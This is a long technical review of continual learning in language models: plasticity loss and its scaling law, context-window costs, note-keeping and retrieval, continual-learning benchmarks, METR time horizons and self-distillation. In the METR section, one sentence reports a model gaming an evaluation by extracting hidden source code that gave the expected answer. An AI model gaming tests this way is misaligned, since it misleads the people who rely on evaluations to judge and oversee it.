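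The scaling laws for forgetting don't separate lost knowledge from lost access to it, since they record the model's loss at one stopping point. A larger model that scores better might have lost less knowledge or merely kept better access to it. The distinction affects how hard the forgetting is to repair. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought back abilities that had seemed lost. A model would have to relearn eroded facts from a record of them, which an office may not have kept.

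## Language-model experiments: whether larger models keep the ability to learn

A model can retain everything it knows and still become slow to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested modern networks for this systematically. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained an image network to tell one pair apart, then another, for thousands of pairs. The pairs don't get harder over time, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it was at best slightly better than a simple linear model at every learning rate shown.

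This can happen even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot, learning to walk on ground with constant friction, improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt.

### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the decline. The first is that some units come to output zero for every example. This can happen because many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is too low. The gradient for these units is then zero too, so training can no longer adjust the weights leading into them. In a long series of digit tasks, this happened to up to 25% of the units.

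The second is that weights grow. Large weights tend to make the error much steeper in some directions than in others, so a learning rate low enough for the steep directions is too low for the rest.

The third is that features become redundant. The effective rank of a layer measures how many independent directions its outputs really use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ·log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the layer's total signal strength in direction k. If 100 directions are equally strong, the effective rank is 100. If one of them has 99% of the strength, it is about 1.1, and the network starts its next task with very little variety to build on.

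These three measures don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, looked the same as ordinary networks on all three but lost more plasticity.

### Resetting units that do little

The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score for each unit:

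u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. At intervals, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers. New units are exempt for a while, since they would otherwise score zero and go straight back into the pool. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

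Continual backpropagation maintained plasticity on the ImageNet pairs throughout the experiment. In another test, a network learned 100 classes of images, five at a time, with the old images still available. With standard training, it ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, and continual backpropagation removed that gap.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for sustained learning. Their results make the case for a new algorithm look weaker, because a simple penalty on large weights also maintained plasticity on the ImageNet pairs, although it only reduced the loss of plasticity on the digit tasks.

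Making networks larger reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it. Among networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer, the smallest lost the most plasticity on the digit tasks, but even the largest lost some within 150 tasks. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) enlarged image networks until they no longer fit on one processor and still could not fully prevent the loss of plasticity.

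### Probing language models with Vietnamese

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether larger language models keep the ability to learn by training a copy of each model on a language absent from the main training. They used transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then the cycle was repeated with new text.

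After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. The researchers plotted its error during this training and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is smaller when the model learns faster. They report the change since the first cycle:

change after cycle k = 100·(AUCₖ/AUC₁ − 1)

The larger models got better at learning Vietnamese at first, because the other languages helped, but models of every size eventually got worse. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onward, while the 83-million-parameter model did not decline until the seventh. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline.

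These effects are small compared with the noise. For example, the smallest model's AUC was 1.7% higher when the probe followed Russian than when it followed English. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore located the start of each decline using only probes that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They also averaged neighbouring measurements.

The reported onset is the point where further training stops helping the model learn Vietnamese, which comes well before serious harm. For the 27-million-parameter model, this onset came after 80 billion tokens. It took 320 billion tokens before the model learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had after the first cycle.

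They also trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, so that the type of data never changed. These models lost plasticity too. The 27-million-parameter model fell behind its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched abruptly. Abrupt switching may therefore speed up the loss, but it cannot be the only cause.

### The onset law

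The table gives the onset for each size, with the number of tasks converted into tokens.

| Parameters | Tasks before onset | Tokens before onset | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12M | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27M | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39M | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53M | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83M | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106M | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
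| 314M | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted these points with a power law:

T = 1.3×10⁻⁵·P^0.8269

T is the number of tasks and P is the number of parameters. Since every task has 5 billion tokens, the onset in tokens is about 65,000·P^0.83. Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, but under this law a model of any finite size eventually reaches it.

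Because the exponent is below 1, the number of tokens at onset grows more slowly than the number of parameters. If developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters, larger models finish pretraining closer to their onset. Under the law, the onset comes at about 1,800 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1,200 at 10 billion and 800 at 100 billion.

This matters more the longer developers train their models. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 10^20 parameters to reach its onset during pretraining. But developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter. Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is more than the roughly 10 trillion tokens at which the law predicts the onset for a model of that size.

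The exponent is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.10 on eight points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, the value at which larger models would come no closer to their onset. The sublinear growth also depends on the smallest and largest models, since the six in between give an exponent of about 1.1. Including the embedding table in the parameter count has an even larger effect, raising the exponent for the same onsets to about 1.5. The table makes up most of the parameters in all but the largest of these models. Leaving it out is reasonable when extrapolating to large models, where it is a small share of the total, but the data leave largely open whether the onset grows more slowly than model size.

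The law suggests that pretraining affects the accounts assistant's ability to learn far more than its work in the office does. Several months of that work come to about 40 million tokens, less than 1% of a single task in this experiment. If the assistant learns slowly, it probably did so before it was deployed. But a provider that trained one shared model on the work of 100,000 offices would add 4 trillion tokens, more than twice the predicted point at which a model with a billion parameters starts to lose its ability to learn.

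Another limitation is that the probe measures how fast a model learns from billions of tokens, whereas the job requires learning from a few dozen corrections. A 1% change in that speed may be a poor predictor of how well the model learns from so few examples.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and trained them to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after it, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on tests of reasoning and question answering. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion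 tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their law predicts onsets of 1.8 trillion and 9 trillion tokens for these two sizes, which agrees with both results. The result at the larger size is weak support for the law, because those models had trained on only a third of the tokens at which it predicts the onset.

The effect Springer and colleagues observed is also partly forgetting. In small models trained for the experiment, they found that the longer a model had been pretrained, the more a weight change of a given size damaged its old knowledge. Gentler fine-tuning protects that knowledge, but the model then learns less. Marek and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their heavily trained tiny model and attributed it to a lack of spare capacity. Lost plasticity and exhausted capacity may be much the same problem, since both get worse as tokens per parameter increase.

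*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also links training length to the ability to learn. It updated six models from three families with newer text, and five of them got better at answering questions about events after their original cutoff. How well a model learned from the newer text varied with how far past the compute-optimal point its developer had trained it, and size alone did not determine it. The paper calls this only a correlation, because the models also differed in data and design.

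### How far ordinary remedies go

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen responds to the plasticity findings by arguing that common techniques such as layer normalisation and weight decay can substantially reduce the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models lost plasticity even though they used both, but their weight decay, set at the usual strength of 0.1, may have been too weak.

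In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. In every group of models, weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. On reasoning tasks, the best value they tried was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those pretrained on 140.

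At 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse (2.621 against 2.609), but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer who looks only at pretraining loss could miss this benefit. Some of the difficulty of teaching current models may therefore come from a weight decay setting that developers chose for another purpose. But Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per task and did not follow it through a long sequence of tasks, so their results don't show whether stronger weight decay delays the onset or changes its exponent.

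Another objection is that experiments exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on digit images with random labels and changed the labels for each task. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. They explain this by the shape of the error surface: a small change moves the best solution only slightly, so training can follow it, while an abrupt change can leave the network stuck at a poor solution.

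This is encouraging because an office's work mostly changes gradually. But Liu and Mou tested only small image networks and a language model cut down to one block, on artificial tasks. Gradual change also failed to protect the very small networks in one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, and the language models trained on an unchanging mixture still lost some of their ability to learn.

Lampinen's main argument is that multi-stage training succeeds, and this does rule out a severe loss of plasticity over a handful of stages. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) found the same on a small scale. It fine-tuned language models in turn on mathematics, programming and general questions, and the later tasks were only mildly harder to learn. Neither case tests a long series of tasks. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks, and in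 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' larger models it appeared only after more than 50.

Their largest model is also about a twenty-fifth the size of Llama-3-8B, so applying the law to the models behind commercial assistants means extrapolating a long way from eight noisy points. According to Dohare and colleagues, developers usually add a lot of new data by discarding the old network and training a new one on everything. This restores plasticity but requires a full training run, and it isn't an option for an assistant on the job.

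## Deployed systems: how far longer contexts and written notes can replace learning in the weights

Today's commercial assistants keep their weights fixed, so use does not erase what they learned in training or reduce their ability to learn. If their context and saved notes could hold six months of useful experience, developers would not need to solve the problems of weight updates.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel sets out the case that longer contexts can replace learning in the weights, then disputes it. AI companies are training models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable answers, betting that this will produce general skill at long, messy problems. The training takes far more examples than a person would need, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of user sessions. Users care about how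 well the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has clearly been improving. A context window that held six months of work could then give the model the experience that makes a new employee productive. Supporters also point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared once developers used enough compute.

### What six months in context would cost

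To process a token, a standard transformer compares it with every earlier token in the context, which is called full attention. In each layer of the network, every token has a key, which later tokens use to judge its relevance, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The system stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. For a context of n tokens,

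cache memory = 2·ℓ·k·b·n

attention compute ≈ 2·ℓ·d·n²

where ℓ is the number of layers, k the count of numbers in each key, b the bytes per number and d the total width of the comparisons. Doubling the length of the context doubles the memory but quadruples the attention compute, because there are twice as many tokens and each has twice as many others to look back at.

Suppose the accounts assistant runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, with ℓ = 80, k = 1,024, b = 2 and d = 8,192. Each token then takes up a third of a megabyte in the cache. Six months of work is 26 weeks of 40 hours, and there are several ways to record it:

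- Notes: 10,000 facts at 20 tokens each.
- Documents: 50 invoices or messages per working day, at 1,000 tokens each.
- Text and audio: 40 million tokens, Epoch AI's rough figure for several months of work.
- Screenshots: at least 2 million tokens an hour, also from Epoch AI's count.

The table assumes chips with 200 GB of memory that perform 4×10^14 operations a second. The reading time includes the ordinary computation through the weights.

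| Record of six months | Tokens | Cache | Chips needed to hold the cache | Time for one chip to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 200,000 | 66 GB | 1 | 3 minutes |
| Documents | 6.5 million | 2.1 TB | 11 | 39 hours |
| Text and audio | 40 million | 13 TB | 66 | 61 days |
| Screenshots | 2.1 billion | 680 TB | 3,400 | 450 years |

The system could spread the reading over the six months and many chips, but the total computation would be the same. With 40 million tokens in context, each new token of an answer also takes about 750 times as much arithmetic as it would with an almost empty context.

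This weakens the argument about shared compute. A training run of 10^26 FLOPs, spread over a billion sessions, comes to 10^17 FLOPs per session, about what it takes to read the notes once. Reading the text and audio takes about 20,000 times as much, and the office can't spread that compute across other users because nobody else can use its records.

Full attention limits how much longer contexts can get as compute grows, because its compute rises with the square of context length. Context windows of a million tokens are already emerging, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. With full attention, increasing that to 40 million tokens takes about 1,600 times the compute. If the compute available to each user grew 2.5-fold a year, that would take eight years. It would take four if attention's compute grew only in proportion to length. Attention that scales better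 with length would therefore change the slope of context length against compute, whereas storing the cache at lower precision saves the same factor at every length. Such attention methods usually use only part of the context, or a compressed version of it, so they can miss something that full attention would find.

### Summaries, notes and retrieval

Commercial systems avoid most of this cost by keeping less in the context. Besides loading saved notes at the start of each session, they use compaction and retrieval, as the essay describes. When a coding agent's context fills up, compaction replaces the record of hours of work with a summary of a few thousand tokens that keeps the main decisions, file changes and unfinished tasks. Retrieval stores the full record outside the context and inserts the passages that seem relevant to the current request.

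Developers have also started training models to manage their own context. In Context-Folding, an agent works on a subtask in a separate branch and keeps only a short summary of the result, which cuts the active context to about a tenth. Researchers from Meta, MIT and the University of Washington report large gains in performance and efficiency from models that edit their own context, according to InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026).

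Compaction usually works within one conversation. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its saved memory. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that dreaming can draw on the sessions of several agents, so it can find recurring mistakes that no single agent would notice. An accounting firm could use something like this to warn all its assistants about a mistake that one of them made.

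Good notes are selective. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással“ kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes how Anthropic had two of its models play the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote nearly a million characters of notes in more than 400 files and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 won four badges with just over 40,000 characters in ten files, mostly about navigation, lessons learned and current goals. Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general, so the notes may explain only part of the difference.

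In another run, the model wrote down the wrong location for a building, so it kept getting lost when it left. An offline review corrected the mistake by comparing the notes with the original log, and the model then reached the next town. This was possible only because the log still existed. An office that deletes its records and keeps only the assistant's summaries would have no way to check them.

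Anthropic also tried a much larger record. Portfolio reports that the system turned about 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless, or 420 million tokens, into a linked wiki over 128 sessions. The wiki raised the model's score on a 25-question test from 13% to 48%. On questions about mergers and acquisitions that required combining several sources, Claude got 87% right with its own wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. These are Anthropic's own results, and the first test is small. They still show that organising a record in advance can work better than searching it when a question arrives, although organising it also takes a lot of compute.

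### Learning new rules from the context

A model may not use the right information even when it is in the context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 1,899 tasks that require knowledge absent from their training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone system. Experts wrote the tasks and put everything needed to solve them in the context. One of the models was also tested without the context and solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

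With the context, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. They did worst when they had to infer a rule from experimental data or work inside a simulated environment, where the average was under 12%. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high added only 2.5 percentage points, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%.

Scores also fell as the input got longer, for every model whose results the paper breaks down by length. Length may not be the only cause, because the tasks that involve inferring rules have the longest inputs, at 16,700 tokens on average against 8,300 for those on specialist knowledge, and would probably be harder at any length. Even the longest inputs in the benchmark are far shorter than a record of six months of work.

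To solve a task, a response must satisfy every item on a list that averages about 17. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 satisfied 76% of the individual items but solved only 22.6% of the tasks in their tests. When it missed only one item, that item was usually a local rule about how to answer rather than a fact. For example, if a manual required an exact warning label whenever an event number was missing from a log, the model might detect that the number was missing but leave out the label.

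Retrieval doesn't solve this, because it looks for text related to the request, and 77% of the local rules could not be inferred from the request. An assistant asked to enter an invoice might find everything on file about the supplier but still miss a general rule that credit notes need a second signature. Zhong and colleagues tried 12 methods of retrieval, reflection and checking, and none scored more than one point higher than giving the model the full context.

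Scores improved when the model listed the rules in the context before answering, then checked its draft against the list and fixed any errors. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%, reported in July 2026 as the best result so far, and two other models gained five to six points each. Spending the same compute on general self-criticism brought no improvement, so at least in this test, extra compute helped only when it was directed at following the rules.

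GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Scores have risen very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning within a session, which measures how efficiently a model picks up the skills it needs in unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score from a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software adapted to it. ARC Prize says the adapted software includes context-management features that OpenAI designed, so better handling of the context may account for much of the difference between the two scores.

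This is good evidence that learning within a session improves as models improve. But the puzzles are closed, and the same action always has the same effect, whereas suppliers rarely respond so predictably. Screen-based work may also be further behind. On *CLBench-V*, a test of learning from contexts that include images, the best of six models scored only 0.28 overall.

### Getting better over repeated work

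*Continual Learning Bench*, a separate project from CL-bench, comes closer to the accounts office because it tests whether a system improves over a series of related jobs. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels and scores higher when it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

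Asawa and colleagues compared agents that keep the whole history in context with agents that write their own notes. The table shows the gain from experience as a percentage of the room left for improvement. It includes figures from their June 2026 paper and from the public leaderboard in late November. The two sets differ slightly in most cases and a great deal in one.

| Model | Full history, paper | Own notes, paper | Full history, leaderboard | Own notes, leaderboard |
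|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Even the best system left about three quarters of the possible improvement unrealised. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The leaderboard supports this less clearly than the paper does, because GPT-5.4 gained more with Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, than with its full history (22.4% against 18.9%). The most expensive system, which maintains a written playbook, cost about $63 per run and gained only around 8%.

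Agents often kept early beliefs even after feedback showed those beliefs were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes carried over the most knowledge when the environment changed, while agents with the full history adapted faster within each new environment. An office would want an agent that does both, since most of its rules last for years but a few change every January.

The results show little sign that larger models learn more on the job. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, against 25.4% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, though that difference is within the noise. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% and its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6.2%, a gap that is harder to attribute to noise. Patel's optimists would have expected the larger model in each pair to gain more, but the models differ in more than size, so this isn't a scaling study.

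The benchmark's series run from 12 to 120 jobs, far short of six months of work, and no model on its leaderboard in late November was newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. It has no human baseline yet, so nobody knows how much of the possible improvement a new employee would achieve.

### Extrapolating from longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides another kind of evidence by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is relevant to continual learning because people learn as they work through a long task. To finish a project lasting months, a model would have to keep track of what it had found out and use it.

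In May 2026 METR put one model's horizon at 16 hours or more. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or six doublings from 16. At four months per doubling, roughly the recent trend, a model would get there in two years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a news report on METR's November update, gives a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes a little under five doublings, or about 17 months at that rate. Both calculations give a date in the spring of 2028.

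Reaching that date would not show that an assistant can learn a job. A model starts each of METR's tasks afresh, so the test doesn't measure whether doing nine tasks makes it better at the tenth. The horizon is also measured in the hours a person would need, so a model that already knows most of what a task requires can finish a week's work without learning anything new. For the accounts office, a better test would be whether the assistant closes June's books with fewer corrections than it needed in January.

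Measurements at these lengths are also uncertain. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. The November update added longer tasks, but METR only estimated how long they would take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

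Company records suggest much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. These figures don't isolate learning on the job either, but they are a reason to expect agents to reach the 1,000-hour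 mark on real work later than 2028.

### Whether notes can do the work of weights

Patel objects to long contexts partly because he thinks a cache that keeps growing as a model learns from more and more users isn't scalable. Lampinen similarly says in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a model can't fit arbitrarily many documents, caches or notes in its context.

This objection is much weaker against keeping notes than against keeping everything. Under the assumptions in the worked example, one office would produce 4 million tokens of notes in ten years, and retrieval could select from them. Lampinen also cites methods that compress a cache into fewer keys and values, and sometimes combine caches made from different collections of text. The objection is stronger for a provider that wants one model to learn from all its customers, because notes from 100,000 offices over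 six months would come to 20 billion tokens, far too much for any context.

Patel also argues that a context preserves the wrong kind of memory. People compress their experience instead of storing it word for word, and he thinks the compression itself helps them generalise. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could create new ones. An experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is wrong before knowing why, and that ability seems hard to write down as a note.

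Writing a note is also a form of compression, as the Pokémon runs show. The lessons of a session can be kept after it ends. In an earlier essay, Patel described writing with a language model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and became good after he had rewritten each one himself. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this a "Skill Issue" and thinks much better tools are possible. He seems right about this example, since a user can save the rewritten paragraphs and load them next time to give the model the same examples. A frozen model can relearn anything it learned from a text by reading it again, as long as the text still fits in the context window.

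However, adding text to the context can interfere with what a model learned from earlier text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. With ordinary in-context learning, they largely lost the first language once they were given the second. Freezing the weights protects what a model learned in training, but apparently not everything it learns from its context.

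### Experience that nobody can simulate

Patel's main objection is about where the experience comes from. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check and easy to repeat. Coding tasks are both. It is also easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but a company can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

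Developers can build copies of common websites and office programs, and better coding models should make this cheaper. Patel expects these copies to solve the problem for computer use, but not for building a business, trading profitably or winning an election, where nobody can rerun events to find out what worked. More compute can't make up for the lack of repeated attempts.

One reply is that training on enough repeatable tasks could make a model a good general learner, able to enter an unfamiliar business and learn within its context from the few events it sees. Patel calls this an open empirical question and doubts that the skill will generalise that far. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that performance can degrade when a company trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. If a model trained on short tasks has trouble with long ones of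 the same kind, it is less likely to master a kind of work it has never practised. But this is a guess based on a single remark, as Patel partly admits, and a developer could reduce the problem by training on longer contexts.

The scarcity of experience is also a better argument for sample efficiency than for weight updates. Patel himself says that training the weights takes enormous numbers of examples, while models already learn from a handful in context. If an office produces only a few dozen corrections, putting them in the context is the better choice today. That would change if a method could write a few examples into the weights without thousands of repetitions.

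Patel's argument for learning in the weights is strongest when a model has many users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for customers, and almost none of this work improves the model. Yet a company finds out what organisations need and which mistakes its model tends to make only when customers use it. Shared notes can pass on some of these lessons within one customer's team. To use a lesson that 100,000 offices each see only once, a provider would have to search a vast store of notes at the right moment or compress the experience into the weights.

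## Experiments with new weight-updating methods: whether their gains grow with scale

Fine-tuning with replay can write new experience into a model's weights, but it needs many examples and a supply of old text. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several other methods. Some change the training target, some restrict which weights are updated, and others train the model while it is in use. Most of the experiments used one model size or a few small ones, so they are better evidence that a method works than of how its advantage changes with compute.

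### Self-distillation

Self-distillation uses a model's in-context learning to train its weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, run two copies of the same model, a teacher that sees a worked example and a student that does not. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student receives only the task, x, and writes its own answer, y.
2. The teacher receives the task and a demonstration, c, of how to do it. It reads the student's answer and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
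3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small way towards the student's new ones.

In symbols, the student minimises

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_T(·|x, c))

where π is the student and π_T the teacher. (In practice, the same divergence with the two models swapped gave better results.) The effect resembles on-policy reinforcement learning without a grader. An answer earns the reward log π_T(y|x, c) − log π(y|x), so the student learns to favour whatever the demonstration makes more likely.

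Suppose a bookkeeper corrects one of the accounts assistant's entries. The teacher has the corrected entry in its context, and the student tries again without it. This can teach the assistant a new supplier's bank details, because the teacher raises the probability of each correct digit. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this, because the student would have to guess the details first.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. When it learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it improved at each skill and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. In a test of new facts, the model studied about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended:

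| Method | Answers fully correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The model trained with self-distillation therefore did almost as well as one that could read the article while answering, and its results on the indirect questions suggest that it had learned the facts rather than memorised particular answers.

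It probably forgets less because the teacher stays close to the original model. The earlier paper *RL's Razor* found that KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting. On the tool-use task, the teacher's divergence was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. The teacher also solved every tool-use problem, while the model without demonstrations solved 42%. Each demonstration contained the answer to the same problem, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's lines of reasoning and found all of them valid.

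#### Whether the advantage grows with model size

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the science experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. Self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

They attribute this to in-context learning, which improves with scale. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the same answers whatever its size. In self-distillation, the model produces its own training target, so a larger model that learns more from a demonstration in context also produces a better target for its student. Extra pretraining compute would then improve the learning method as well as the model.

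The reversal at 3 billion parameters is more informative than the growth from four points to seven. A gap in accuracy can widen even under a constant multiplier, because accuracy tends to rise fastest in the middle of its range. But a constant multiplier greater than 1 would put the new method ahead at every size, as long as accuracy rises with size, so if the reversal is real, the gain depends on scale.

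The gain may not keep growing with model size. The smallest model may be too small for in-context learning to be useful, and the gain could level off once a model can make use of most demonstrations. Three sizes and one task are too few to tell whether this is the case. The size comparison also measured accuracy on the new task, not forgetting, so we don't yet know whether larger models gain more in retention. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. If these ratios stay the same as models grow, they don't affect the slope.

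#### What the teacher cannot pass on

A student can learn from this teacher only what the teacher has learned from its context. Even the best model tested on CL-bench failed most of the tasks, so it would usually have made a poor teacher for them. Better in-context learning would raise this limit, so in this respect self-distillation depends on progress with long contexts rather than replacing it.

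The demonstrations also have to be good. When the teacher was given the disaster articles but no worked answers, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work, though these are mostly what an assistant gets. The demonstrations don't need to include reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on medical answers alone improved from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation, but fell to 23.5% with supervised fine-tuning. This suits an office, where corrections usually give the right entry but not the reasoning behind it.

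The method does not eliminate forgetting. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up, points out that the method trains the student to match the teacher's predictions completely, which favours learning over stability as much as possible. A student that moved only part of the way towards those predictions would presumably forget less but also learn less.

### Updating a few memory slots

Another way to protect old knowledge is to leave most weights unchanged. LoRA also trains relatively few weights, but those weights affect every token the model processes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead used a model in which each token reads only a tiny part of a large memory. They replaced one feedforward layer, which normally applies the same weights to every token, with a table of a million key-value pairs. For each token, the layer finds the 32 best-matching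 keys in each of four lookups and combines their values.

Training all the slots that the new material touches would still cause forgetting, because some of them do general work such as predicting grammar. For each batch of new text, the method therefore gives every slot a score:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σc] · log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses slot i, B is the number of batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the experiments), and b(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. The score is high for slots that the new batch uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

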